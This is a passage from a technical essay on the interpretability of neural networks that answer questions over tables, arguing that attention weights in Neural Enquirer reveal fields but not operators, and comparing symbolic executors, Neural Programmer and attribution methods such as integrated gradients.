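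The end-to-end map for Q5 gives no such assurance, because its first two executors may already have passed on values from other fields. A field can be ruled out only if its weight is low at every step, so two clear panels late in the map are not enough.

### Operands without operators

Suppose an executor puts all its weight on `#_duration`, and one number in each row annotation stores the duration. Pooling then keeps the largest stored number. If the Annotator stores the negative of the duration instead, the same pooling finds the minimum.

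| City | `#_duration` | Stored as it is | Stored as its negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Athens | 35 | 35 | −35 |
| Beijing | 30 | 30 | −30 |
| London | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Result of pooling | | 40 (the longest) | −20 (the shortest) |

The weights and read vectors are identical in the two cases. The only difference is a minus sign inside the Annotator, which can depend on whether the question contains "longest" or "shortest". The Annotator could also store both versions in separate positions. Pooling would then produce both the maximum and the minimum, and the next executor could pick whichever the question requires. In such a network, it would be wrong to describe the step as finding only a maximum or only a minimum.

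Attention weights omit the sign of a word's effect in simpler networks too. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed a text classifier with one attention layer, whose output depends on the weights, the vectors they multiply and a final linear layer. Softmax weights are always positive, so a large weight doesn't show which way a word pushes the classification. In their sentiment analysis example, every method they compared marked "questionable" as important, but only two showed that it counted against a positive verdict, and neither was based on attention weights.

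The weights don't show the operator in any trained executor, because the formula for them contains nothing about what the Annotator will do. People who read a map beside its question can often guess the operator, but they get it from a word such as "longest" in the question rather than from the weights.

Mou and colleagues used a neural executor's attention to pretrain their symbolic executor, which could copy field choices but had no operator choices to copy. After pretraining, the symbolic executor answered almost no queries correctly, but its accuracy rose sharply within a few rounds of further training on answers. By their count, a four-step query with six operators and ten fields has nearly 13 million possible traces. Knowing the right field at every step would reduce these to 1,296, which explains both results: the operators still had to be found, but the search was far easier.

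### One set of weights for every row

"How many people participated in the Games in Beijing?" and the same question about London could produce identical field attention, with the weight on `host_city` at the step that looks up the city, even though the network must select different rows. In every trained network of this design, an executor computes its field weights before it reads any row at that step, so the result of its own filter cannot influence them.

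Later weights can depend, through the table annotation, on the outcome of an earlier step, such as whether it found a match. In Q5, Executor-5's probabilities show which row supplied the answer, but the map does not show which other rows passed the filter on participants.

Anyone who says that Executor-3 kept the rows with fewer than 3,000 participants is therefore claiming that it used a particular field, made a particular comparison and selected a particular set of rows. Its attention weights provide direct evidence only about the field.

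### A small weight can carry the deciding value

Even the claim about the field is less certain than a plot makes it look. For example, an executor might process two rows, each with fields A and B, and give A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. The embeddings might also keep the fields separate, with A's value in the first coordinate and B's in the second.

| Row | Value in A | Value in B | Read vector |
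|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | (4.5, 0.1) |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | (1.8, 0.9) |

A next layer that ignores the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 10 exactly recovers B's values, 1 and 9. It ranks row 2 first, whereas ranking by A would put row 1 first. In an attention map, A would be a dark square and B a pale one, and most people would conclude that the executor had ranked the rows by A.

Actual cell embeddings contain only numbers between −1 and 1, but the example still holds if we divide every value by 10. The table encoder can also come close to giving each field its own coordinates. Each coordinate of a cell embedding is the tanh of a sum that includes one part from the cell's value and another from the field name. If the value's part varies between −1 and 1 and the field's part is 0, the coordinate varies between about −0.76 and 0.76. If the field's part is −5, the coordinate stays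 within 0.001 of −1 whatever the value. A field's values can thus change some coordinates and leave others almost constant. The constants shift every row's read vector equally, so they don't affect the ranking.

The equations permit a network that gives a useful field a small weight and magnifies it in the next layer, but training may never produce one. A small weight also shrinks the training signal that reaches the field's embeddings, and a larger weight would usually make the field easier to use. But the end-to-end objective doesn't reward large weights in themselves. Once the next layer has learned to multiply by 10 and the answers are right, training puts little pressure on the weight to rise. A field with a weight of 0.1 could therefore still matter, while a weight of 0.001 would have to be multiplied by 1,000 to have the same effect.

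### Routes around the current weights

The Annotator's other inputs, the query embedding and the previous annotations, bypass the current field attention.

Annotations from previous steps allow a step to act on a field that it does not currently attend to. If Executor-3 attends to `year` and Executor-4 to `#_duration` for the question "Which city hosted the longest Games before 2008?", the natural interpretation is that Executor-3 filters the rows by year and Executor-4 finds the maximum. But Executor-3 could instead copy each row's year into its annotation and leave the comparison with 2008 to Executor-4.

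| City | Year, carried forward from Executor-3 | Duration, read by Executor-4 | Number stored by Executor-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2000 | 20 | 20 |
| Athens | 2004 | 35 | 35 |
| Beijing | 2008 | 30 | 0 |
| London | 2012 | 40 | 0 |

Executor-4 stores the duration if the year is before 2008 and 0 otherwise. Pooling gives 35, the right duration. One executor does both the filtering and the pooling for the maximum, but the attention map is the same as if two executors had split these two steps.

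Any network that answers such queries step by step must carry some information forward, or it would lose the result of a filter. Yin and colleagues rely on this to explain their two-table network. A network's weights don't show whether it carries finished results or raw values. They do show the earliest step at which it could use a field's values, because an executor can use them only if the field has weight at that step or had weight earlier. If `year` has no weight before Executor-3, no earlier step can have compared the years in the table.

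Every Annotator receives the query embedding directly. Since the weights are identical for the Beijing and London questions, the network has to match the city against the query somewhere after the weighted sum, so the map doesn't show some of the work that depends on the question. In principle, nearly all of that work could be missing from the map. If every field had a weight of 0.1 at every step and the embeddings kept the fields distinguishable, the read vectors would contain all ten fields at a tenth of their strength. Each Annotator could then use the query to pick out the field it needed, and the answers could be right even though the map was uniformly grey.

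Something similar can happen in transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models. Lopardo and colleagues cite work by Li and others in which a transformer with uniform attention comes close to the best achievable performance because its other parts compensate. Neural Enquirer's attention did not become uniform in training, since the maps for Q5 and Q7 show that its later executors concentrated their weights on particular fields. The Annotator could still have done part of the selection.

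Weights can also carry information themselves. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, trained classifiers on film reviews but let attention fall only on a review's first five words and on four filler letters, A to D, which were the same in every review. The network computed the weights from the whole review. In the version that just summed the weighted vectors, 68% of the weight went to A for positive reviews, and 93% went to B, C and D for negative ones. The letters contain no information about the review, so the distribution of weight among them conveyed a classification the network had already made.

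An executor could likewise attend to one field for "longest" and another for "shortest" just to pass on which of the two words the query contains. It has less need to do so than the film-review classifier, because its Annotator already receives the query and the table annotation, which determine the weights.

### Weight and vector length

A weight's effect also depends on the vector it multiplies, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed for transformers in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. A transformer's attention outputs a weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_j f(\mathbf{x}_j)$, where $f$ is a learned transformation of each input vector. A large weight $\alpha_j$ on a short vector $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ adds little, so they measured the length of the product, $\lVert \alpha_j f(\mathbf{x}_j)\rVert$, instead of the weight alone.

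The same algebra applies to an executor. The Annotator's first layer multiplies the read vector by a learned matrix, $\mathbf{W}_r^{\ell}$, and that multiplication can move inside the sum:

$$\mathbf{W}_r^{\ell}\,\mathbf{r}_m^{\ell} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\tilde\omega^{\ell}(\mathbf{f}_n)\,\mathbf{W}_r^{\ell}\,\mathbf{e}_{mn}.$$

The counterpart of their measure is thus $\tilde\omega^{\ell}(\mathbf{f}_n)\,\lVert\mathbf{W}_r^{\ell}\mathbf{e}_{mn}\rVert$, which anyone with the trained network can calculate. In the example with fields A and B, the matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 0 and the second by 10. Field A contributes 0 in both rows, and field B contributes 1 and 9. The corrected measure shows that field B decided the ranking, which the weights alone do not show.

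This measure also has a limitation when the task is to choose between rows. All the cells in a column share a field name, so their embeddings may share a large constant part, which makes the vectors long but adds the same amount to every row. Whether a field helps to tell two rows apart depends on the length of the difference between their transformed embeddings, multiplied by the weight. Even this product measures only what enters the Annotator at that step. It does not identify the operator or what came in through earlier annotations.

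Kobayashi and colleagues found the largest mismatches at markers and punctuation in BERT, a transformer language model. The marker that separates passages drew very large weights, but its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. They also used a translation network to guess which German and English words correspond, and compared the guesses with a reference alignment. The weights alone were informative in both settings tested, but at the best layer, replacing them with the lengths of the weighted vectors cut the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0% in one setting and from 47.7% to 41.4% in the other.

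The separator result supports an earlier suggestion that BERT puts weight on the marker when there is no useful information to gather. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so even an idle step must assign weight somewhere. This could also explain the weights of Executors 1 and 2 on Q5.

Later work has kept the basic point and added direction to length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each weighted vector points along the final sum $\mathbf{o}$:

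$$c_j = \alpha_j\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}_j\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{o}\rVert}\,\cos(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{v}_j).$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the transformed vector of input $j$. The contributions sum to 1, but some can be negative. Suppose three fields have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their transformed vectors are the single numbers −0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.25, and the contributions are −0.80, 1.08 and 0.72, so the field with the largest weight has a negative contribution.

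In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the weight alone explained 45% of the variation in these contributions for tokens (words or pieces of words) after the first. Weight and length together explained 58%, and weight and direction 83%. Those figures partly reflect how Cunningham and Muça Cirone define a contribution, so their removal tests are more independent evidence. In four language models, they deleted the vectors that each measure ranked as most or least important and recorded how much the models' predictions worsened. The full measure predicted the damage best and raw weights worst. They excluded tokens like BERT's separator, whose deletion does unusually large damage.

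Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines them as tokens that receive large weights but contribute little. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five open-weight models, the sink's vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than the others. But when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the sink's vector towards zero in Llama, the model's predictions steadily worsened. They attribute this to the vector's direction, which opposes the other vectors and cancels some of their accumulated noise.

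The gap between weight and contribution also varies between trained models. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In four of them, a few image patches held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. But in the Gemma-4 models, heavily weighted patches had vectors of ordinary length and did affect the output. A contribution depends on both the weight and the vector in every network, but researchers have to measure how misleading the weights are in a particular one. Yin and colleagues published Neural Enquirer's weights without the vector lengths.

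## How often do the attended fields match the correct steps?

Yin and colleagues never counted how often the field with the most weight was the correct one. Mou and colleagues came closest to doing so. They worked on the same synthetic Olympic task and had the correct execution trace for every query, which they used only for testing. They aimed to build a faster and more accurate system, so their figure for field attention is a by-product of their training method, and what it measures depends on how that method works.

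### An executor whose steps can be checked

Mou and colleagues trained two systems on the same questions, tables and answers. One is a neural executor much like Neural Enquirer. The other is a symbolic executor, which chooses an operator and a field at each step. An ordinary program then carries out the operation exactly. The symbolic executor has six operators and a stop signal to choose from.

| Operator | What it does with the chosen field |
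|---|---|
| `select_row` | picks the row whose value the question mentions |
| `less_than` | keeps rows with a smaller value than the row picked before |
| `greater_than` | keeps rows with a larger value than the row picked before |
| `argmin` | picks the remaining row with the smallest value |
| `argmax` | picks the remaining row with the largest value |
| `select_value` | returns the value in the picked row |

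With these operators, "Which country hosted the longest game before the game in Athens?" takes four steps: `select_row` on `host_city`, `less_than` on `year`, `argmax` on `#_duration`, and `select_value` on `host_country`. Yin and colleagues divide the same query into five steps because they count retrieving the year of the Athens Games as a separate step. Whether an attention map matches the correct steps therefore depends partly on the list of operators. Two executors in a row should attend to `year` if the query has five steps, but only one should if it has four.

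One small recurrent network chooses the operators and another chooses the fields. Both take the question as input but nothing from the table, so their choices cannot depend on what an earlier step found. After each step, the symbolic executor stores a 0 or 1 for each row to show whether it has selected that row. This lets anyone see what it did, which is impossible with a row annotation of 20 unlabelled numbers.

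This allows two separate scores. Answer accuracy is the share of queries for which the system returns the right cell, and trace accuracy is the share for which every operator and field is right.

### Attention as a source of labels

The symbolic executor is easy to read but hard to train, because its choices are discrete and a gradient cannot pass back through them from the answer. Mou and colleagues instead used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method in which the executor samples a trace, receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that earned a reward. They sampled ten traces per question and had the executor make about one choice in ten at random to keep it exploring.

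This worked badly. Of three runs from different random starting points, one still had almost no correct traces after 2,000 passes through the data. The other two took 200 passes to start improving, then levelled off at about 50% correct traces and 75% correct answers.

Mou and colleagues therefore turned to the neural executor for help. Their conference slides set out the procedure in stages:

1. Train the neural executor end to end.
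2. Take the field with the most weight at each step as a label, and train the symbolic executor's field selector to predict these labels.
3. Train the whole symbolic executor with REINFORCE.
4. Use the fields it now chooses as labels for the neural executor's attention.

The second stage lasted 40 passes and gave the symbolic executor no information about operators. Mou and colleagues report that field selection was up to 70% accurate by the end of this stage. The table shows the test results after the third stage, alongside results for the neural executor and a symbolic executor trained by REINFORCE alone.

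| Query type | Neural executor: answers | REINFORCE alone: answers | REINFORCE alone: traces | With pretraining: answers | With pretraining: traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select_Where | 96.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Superlative | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Where_Superlative | 80.4% | 51.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Nest | 60.5% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
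| All types | 84.0% | 75.8% | 49.5% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

The labels raised trace accuracy on nested queries from 0% to 100%. Mou and colleagues gave the system no correct traces during training, but they did tell it how many steps each training query needed.

### Half the answers right, none of the traces

With REINFORCE alone, the symbolic executor answered 52.5% of the nested queries correctly but got none of their traces right. This fits Mou and colleagues' estimate that a program that gets the nested step wrong still has an even chance of answering correctly.

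The even chance follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model ignores the words "before the game in Athens" and returns the country with the longest Games in the whole table. In the four-row table with Sydney, Athens, Beijing and London, this shortcut never works, because the longest Games (London) are also the latest. But a random table is kinder to it. Take ten rows with distinct years and durations that are independent of each other, and let $k$ be the number of Games before Athens. The shortcut is right when the longest Games of all ten are among those $k$, which has probability $k/10$. If at least one row qualifies, $k$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9, so the average is

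$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\frac{k}{10} = \frac{4.5}{9} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The result is one half for a table of any size. The symbolic executor's recorded traces confirm that something like this happened, since every nested trace was wrong but about half the answers were right.

Neural Enquirer leaves no such traces, so for that network the calculation provides only a point of comparison. The 60.5% and 64.7% that Yin and colleagues report on nested queries are slightly better than the shortcut. A hypothetical network that carries out the sub-query on a share $s$ of nested queries, and ignores it but is right half the time on the rest, would have an accuracy of $s + (1-s)/2$. To reach 64.7%, it would need an $s$ of only about 29%, and more than half of its right answers would be lucky. Neural Enquirer itself may not work this way.

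Even a share of 29% may be more than the accuracy requires. A model could use the word "before" without finding Athens in the table. Suppose ten Games, in order of year, lasted 22, 36, 30, 25, 33, 28, 40, 31, 27 and 38 days.

| Place of Athens in the sequence | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 1st Games (22 days) |
| 3rd to 7th | 2nd Games (36 days) |
| 8th to 10th | 7th Games (40 days) |

The model that ignores the condition always picks the seventh Games, which is correct for three of the nine possible positions of Athens. Always picking the second Games would be correct for five. On random tables, always picking the row that is correct for the most positions gives the right answer about 66% of the time, slightly more often than Neural Enquirer.

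The exact version of this strategy would be hard for an executor because it requires comparing many rows. In a much easier, rough version, the network could give each row a score that rises with its duration and falls with its year, using only values from that row, and then pick the row with the highest score. Such a network would attend to `year` and `#_duration` and would not need `host_city`, except perhaps to return an answer. This closely resembles the end-to-end map for Q7, where the only clear field attention is on `year` and then `#_duration`. Those two panels could come from either a filter followed by a maximum or a score that favors long, early Games.

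There is some evidence that this does not apply to every version of Neural Enquirer. The 68.0% that Yin and colleagues obtained on nested queries in SQL-like notation is a little above 66%, so that network probably used the sub-query at least sometimes. The margin is small, though, and the 66% figure assumes that no two rows tie, which the random tables may not guarantee. A direct test would be to change only the year in the Athens row and check whether the answer changes when it should.

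### Spurious programs and the tables that expose them

Pasupat and Liang would call a program spurious if it skips the condition and still returns the right country. Their task was harder than the Olympic one, with questions that people had written about real Wikipedia tables. For each question, they searched for every logical form, up to a size limit, that produced the known answer, and found about 25,000 on average. Some of these are legitimate alternatives. On a smaller set of questions where they had written a correct form by hand, about 3,000 forms on average behaved just like it. Most of the rest presumably produced the answer by accident.

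Pasupat and Liang separated correct programs from spurious ones by changing the data. They made new versions of each table by resampling the cells within each column, then asked crowd workers to answer the same question on five of the new versions. In one, the last first-place finish was in China, but the spurious program that takes the first-place row with the largest time returned Germany. When the workers' answers didn't accidentally rule out the correct program, they ruled out 92.1% of the spurious ones.

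Spurious programs also harm training, because rewarding them teaches the model wrong links between words and operations. *From Language to Programs* (2017) gives an example from instructions about small scenes of people in coloured clothes. If the model is rewarded for a program that produces the right final scene by chance, it can learn that "man in the yellow hat" means a person with a red shirt.

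One remedy is to reward a program only after it has been right several times. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) used a dataset in which each true-or-false statement comes with four images. A program received a reward only if it was right about all four, which cut the chance of succeeding at random from 1/2 to 1/16. Similarly, if each nested Olympic query came with four independent tables, a program that ignored the condition would be right on all four about one time in sixteen.

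Larger models still have this problem. Current systems that turn questions into SQL often train on a reward for producing the right result on an example database. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, checked the rewarded queries of the language model Kimi-K2.6 with a program that searches for a small database on which two queries give different results. On average, 32.8% of the rewarded queries differed from the correct one, and the share did not fall over 300 training steps. In their example, the correct query averages a customer's order totals, while the generated one averages the prices of single items. The two agree on the example database because each of that customer's orders contains one item.

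In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) applied a similar search to ten systems on the BIRD benchmark, and the systems' measured accuracy dropped by 11.3% to 14.2%. But they also found that when a generated query and the reference disagreed, the reference was often wrong, and some questions allowed both interpretations.

A trace that differs from the reference can therefore still be valid. The Where_Superlative results of Mou and colleagues may be an example. After pretraining, 9.0% of those traces counted as wrong, but only 0.1% of the answers were. If the faulty traces had led to right answers half the time by luck, about 4.5% of the answers should have been wrong. Most of these traces probably did the same operation through different steps, or differed from the reference in a way that rarely affected the answer. Answer accuracy can credit right answers reached through wrong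 steps, so trace accuracy is a much better guide to how a system reached its answers, though it can count valid traces as wrong.

### What a figure of 70% supports

The 70% that Mou and colleagues report is the accuracy of the symbolic executor's selector after it had learned from the neural executor's attention. The share of steps at which the neural executor itself attended to the right field could be higher or lower.

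The selector could be more accurate than its labels. Suppose that for some kind of question the neural executor attends to the right field 40% of the time and scatters its other choices over the remaining nine fields. A selector that learns to predict the most common label will pick the right field every time. The selector could also be less accurate than its labels, because it sees only the question, while field attention can also depend on the table through the table annotation. The labels also discard the size of the weights, so a top field with a weight of 0.3 counted as much as one with a weight of 1.0. The words "up to" suggest that 70% was the best result, not a typical one.

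Even so, 70% is far above chance. With ten fields to choose from, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The question itself mentions most of the fields, so a stricter baseline is a guesser that knows which fields a query needs but assigns them to the steps at random. It would get one step right per query on average. If the four query types need two, two, three and four steps, and no query uses a field twice, that is 4 steps out of 11, or 36%. The attention evidently carried information about the order of the fields as well as their names.

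Mou and colleagues give no breakdown by step or by query type, so the maps of nested queries could all contain errors. This would happen if the selector were right at the last two steps of every query and wrong at every earlier one. It would then score 8 out of 11 (73%) if all query types were equally common, or 10 out of 15 (67%) if nested queries were twice as common as each other type, as in Yin and colleagues' training data. The reported 70% falls between these two figures, although other patterns would fit it too. If the errors were instead spread evenly and independently over the steps, the selector would get all four fields right on about 24% of nested queries ($0.7^4$).

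A match at the last step should also count for less than a match at the other steps. The correct field for this step is the column that contains the answer, and training on answers directly rewards the neural executor for finding that column. Mou and colleagues obtained the field weights for this step by summing the answer probabilities in each column. A match therefore mostly shows that the network identified the kind of thing the question asked for, and it reveals little about how the network chose the row.

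The one published map from end-to-end training is wrong only at the first of its four steps, which is consistent with the errors coming early. But this map may be better than average. If every nested query had looked like it, and the shorter queries had no errors, the labels would have been right at 10 steps out of 11, or 91%. They were right less often, so either many maps were worse than the published one, or the selector lost a good deal of accuracy in copying them.

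These figures cover only operands. The neural executor has no full trace accuracy because its steps have no operators to compare with the reference, and Mou and colleagues left that column of their results blank. Row gates might have made part of this comparison possible, but they failed in a pilot experiment. Mou and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because a one-bit gate holds less information than a vector. In their slides, they call the attention over columns "naturally interpretable" but still rate the neural executor's interpretability as low. These judgements are compatible because a clear choice of column can still lead to a row annotation that nobody can read.

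### Why useful labels need not be faithful

The attention labels could have raised the symbolic executor's score on nested traces from 0% to 100% without being right about every step. Suppose the attention supplies the right field at the last three steps and a useless one at the first, as in the published map. The symbolic executor then has to find one field and four operators, which leaves $10 \times 6^4 = 12{,}960$ possible traces, a thousand times fewer than without any labels. REINFORCE can search these traces, and its reward for the right answer can correct the first field. The 100% is the symbolic executor's score after this correction, so it doesn't show that the neural executor followed the right steps throughout.

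Models often improve in training even when the training signal is wrong much of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards in the training of language models. In one study, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Another model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. Still, a large improvement after training does not imply that the training signal was accurate, let alone that it described the inner workings of whatever produced it.

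Even entirely correct labels may not be faithful to how the neural executor reached its own answers. A label helps the selector if it names the right field, whether or not the executor used that field. A hand-written rule that linked "before" to `year` and "longest" to `#_duration` could also have supplied helpful labels without any executor. Mou and colleagues measured agreement with the correct program, but only an intervention could show whether the neural executor's answers depended on those fields.

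The fourth stage of the procedure gives a clearer sign that the original attention fell short. When Mou and colleagues fed the symbolic executor's fields back to the neural executor, its answer accuracy rose from 84.0% to 96.5%. Yin and colleagues had reached 96.4% with step-by-step training on the true fields, and Mou and colleagues attributed the 0.1-point difference to chance. The feedback rewards weight on the labelled field, and the reward has almost no effect where that weight is already close to 1. The gain of more than twelve points therefore suggests that, before the feedback, the network had often put much of its weight on the wrong fields.

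## Does it help to fix the list of operations in advance?

Mou and colleagues could not check their neural executor's operators because its steps have no explicit ones to print. *Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) removes this obstacle by using a short list of operations written by hand, such as counting rows or comparing numbers, and leaving only the choice among them to training. Like Neural Enquirer, the network learns from questions, tables and answers alone.

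### One operation and one column per step

Neural Programmer runs for four steps. At step $t$, a component called the selector computes one probability distribution over the operations and another over the columns:

$$\boldsymbol\alpha_t^{\mathrm{op}} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathbf{U}\tanh(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{op}}[\mathbf{q};\mathbf{h}_t])\right), \qquad \boldsymbol\alpha_t^{\mathrm{col}} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathbf{P}\tanh(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{col}}[\mathbf{q};\mathbf{h}_t])\right).$$

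Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the question vector and $\mathbf{h}_t$ summarises the choices made at earlier steps. The matrix $\mathbf{U}$ holds a learned vector for each operation, and $\mathbf{P}$ holds a vector for each column name. The column distribution corresponds to field attention. The operation distribution has no counterpart in Neural Enquirer, where the choice of operator happens somewhere inside the Annotator.

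The first version has nine operations: `sum`, `count`, `difference`, `greater`, `lesser`, `and`, `or`, `assign` (which copies table entries into the answer) and `reset`. They share a row selector, a list with one number per row that records which rows are selected. Every number starts at 1, and `reset` sets them all back to 1. For comparisons, the network also picks a number from the question to compare with.

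During training, the network runs every operation on every column and adds up the results in proportion to their probabilities. If $z_o[i][j]$ is the result of operation $o$ for row $i$ and column $j$, the row selector becomes

$$\rho_t[i] = \sum_{o}\sum_{j}\alpha_t^{\mathrm{op}}(o)\,\alpha_t^{\mathrm{col}}(j)\,z_o[i][j],$$

where $o$ runs over the operations that select rows. This is soft selection. At test time the network switches to hard selection, which sets the highest probability in each distribution to 1 and the rest to 0, so only one term of the sum remains.

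For the question "How many Games took place after 2002?", one step might put all its column probability on `year` but split its operation probability between `greater` (0.6) and `lesser` (0.4). The next step would count the selected rows.

| City | `year` | `greater` alone | `lesser` alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2000 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Athens | 2004 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Beijing | 2008 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
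| London | 2012 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Count | | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |

The blend gives 2.2, which neither operation would produce. Describing the step as `greater` would be wrong, even though `greater` has the highest probability. A blend can also be right by accident. With probabilities of 0.5 each, the count would be 2 whenever the question names a year in which no Games were held. The problem gets worse over several steps. If the most probable operation had a probability of 0.6 at each of four steps, the program made up of those four operations would have a joint probability of only 13%.

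Hard selection removes this ambiguity. The network runs only `greater` on `year` and gets 3. The operation has no learned parameters, so it compares years the same way regardless of training. The row selector contains only zeros and ones, so printing it after each step shows which rows remain. None of this is possible with Neural Enquirer, which still blends its columns at test time and stores its results in unlabelled vectors.

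The first version has one exception, a `text match` operation that Neelakantan and colleagues added for tables with text entries. This operation is itself a small trained network that gives each cell a score between 0 and 1. Its name describes what it should do, so a printed program containing it is only a partial record of what ran.

Training needs the blend because discrete choices block the gradient, as they do in Mou and colleagues' symbolic executor. But the reported scores come from hard selection, so a network that depended on blending would lose accuracy in the test. On tables with a single column of numbers, the network answered every question correctly, and Neelakantan and colleagues inspected the programs by hand. With ten columns, it reached 99.13%, although only about 62% of the question templates in the test had appeared in training.

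The network also handled larger tables and larger numbers than it had trained on, as expected from a program that really adds or counts. On an easier version of the task, a conventional recurrent network scored close to 80% but fell to 30% when the range of the numbers widened. Neural Programmer scored 100% on that task, and Neelakantan and colleagues attribute its consistent accuracy across scales to hard selection.

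### Programs for Wikipedia tables

The cells in those tables were random numbers, so a wrong program would rarely produce the right sum. Real tables contain far more regularities that can lead a wrong program to the right answer. The WikiTableQuestions dataset, introduced in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015), has 22,033 questions that crowd workers wrote about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. The test tables do not appear in training.

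Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016) expanded the list to 15 operations for this dataset in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*. The additions include `argmax` and `argmin`, `select` (which marks entries that match a phrase in the question), and four operations that depend on row order: `first`, `last`, `previous` and `next`. A single network answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly, close to the 37.1% achieved by the best conventional semantic parser of the time. Two standard neural networks stayed below 10% on the development questions. Training with hard selection and REINFORCE failed completely, probably because a random search through millions of programs almost never earned a reward.

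Neelakantan and colleagues published some of the programs that led to correct answers. Five appear below, with the column in brackets where an operation uses one.

| Question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which section is longest? | `reset` | `reset` | `argmax` (kilometers) | `print` (name) |
| What opponent is listed last on the table? | `last` | `reset` | `last` | `print` (opponent) |
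| Who had more silver medals, Cuba or Brazil? | `argmax` (nation) | `select` (nation) | `argmax` (silver) | `print` (nation) |
| Who was the next appointed director after Lee P. Brown? | `select` (name) | `next` | `last` | `print` (name) |
| What team is listed previous to Belgium? | `select` (team) | `previous` | `first` | `print` (team) |

Neelakantan and colleagues point out that the last three questions have simpler solutions. The definitions of the operations show which steps had no effect on the answer. In the program for Cuba and Brazil, `select` ignores the rows selected so far, so it overwrites the result of the first `argmax`. In the program for the last opponent, `reset` discards the result of the first `last`. A faithful record still has to include both steps because they ran. With Neural Enquirer, by contrast, nobody could tell from the map for Q5 whether the first two executors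 affected the answer.

The programs for the director and for Belgium are correct only when `select` matches a single entry. If Lee P. Brown appeared in rows 2 and 5, `next` would mark rows 3 and 6, and `last` would keep row 6, which contains the director after Brown's second appearance. The program happens to work on the given table, but a person who reads it can predict what kind of table would make it fail. They couldn't predict this from an attention map, because the failure depends on the operators.

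Printing the program shows which choice the network made, but not why. Neelakantan and colleagues trained 15 copies of Neural Programmer that differed only in their random starting numbers. For 50.5% of the development questions, at least one copy was right, while a single copy was right on 34.1%, so for many questions the program depended on the random start.

### Tracing a choice back to the question

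Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues investigated the reasons in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018). They trained a copy of Neural Programmer that scored 33.5% on the validation questions. They then measured how much each word of a question contributed to the choice of each operation, using integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

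An ordinary gradient can miss an important input when the output has already levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although without $x$ the output would have been 0 as well. Integrated gradients instead starts from a neutral input $x'$, called the baseline, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

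$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + u\,(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,du .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between $F(x)$ and $F(x')$.

For Neural Programmer, $F$ is the probability of the selected operation or column, and the baseline is an empty question with the table left in place. The later version of the network also has attention weights over the question's words, but Sundararajan and colleagues warn that in a recurrent network a word can affect the output by routes that bypass attention. Neural Programmer has such a route because the selector also receives the final summary of the whole question.

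Integrated gradients, its inventors say, doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses. It also explains only differences from the baseline, so it doesn't attribute an operation to any word if the network would have chosen that operation for an empty question.

### The first row of a medal table

The network correctly answered "Which nation earned the most gold medals?", one of the questions that Mudrakarta and colleagues examined. The table lists the operations and columns the network chose for this question and for an empty one.

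| Step | Chosen for the question | Chosen for an empty question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `reset`, gold | `reset`, bronze |
| 2 | `previous`, gold | `previous`, bronze |
| 3 | `first`, gold | `argmax`, total |
| 4 | `print`, nation | `print`, nation |

The operation `previous` moves every selection up one row. When all the rows are selected, this just drops the last one. Here are the steps on a small table with made-up medal counts:

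| Nation | Gold | After `reset` | After `previous` | After `first` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
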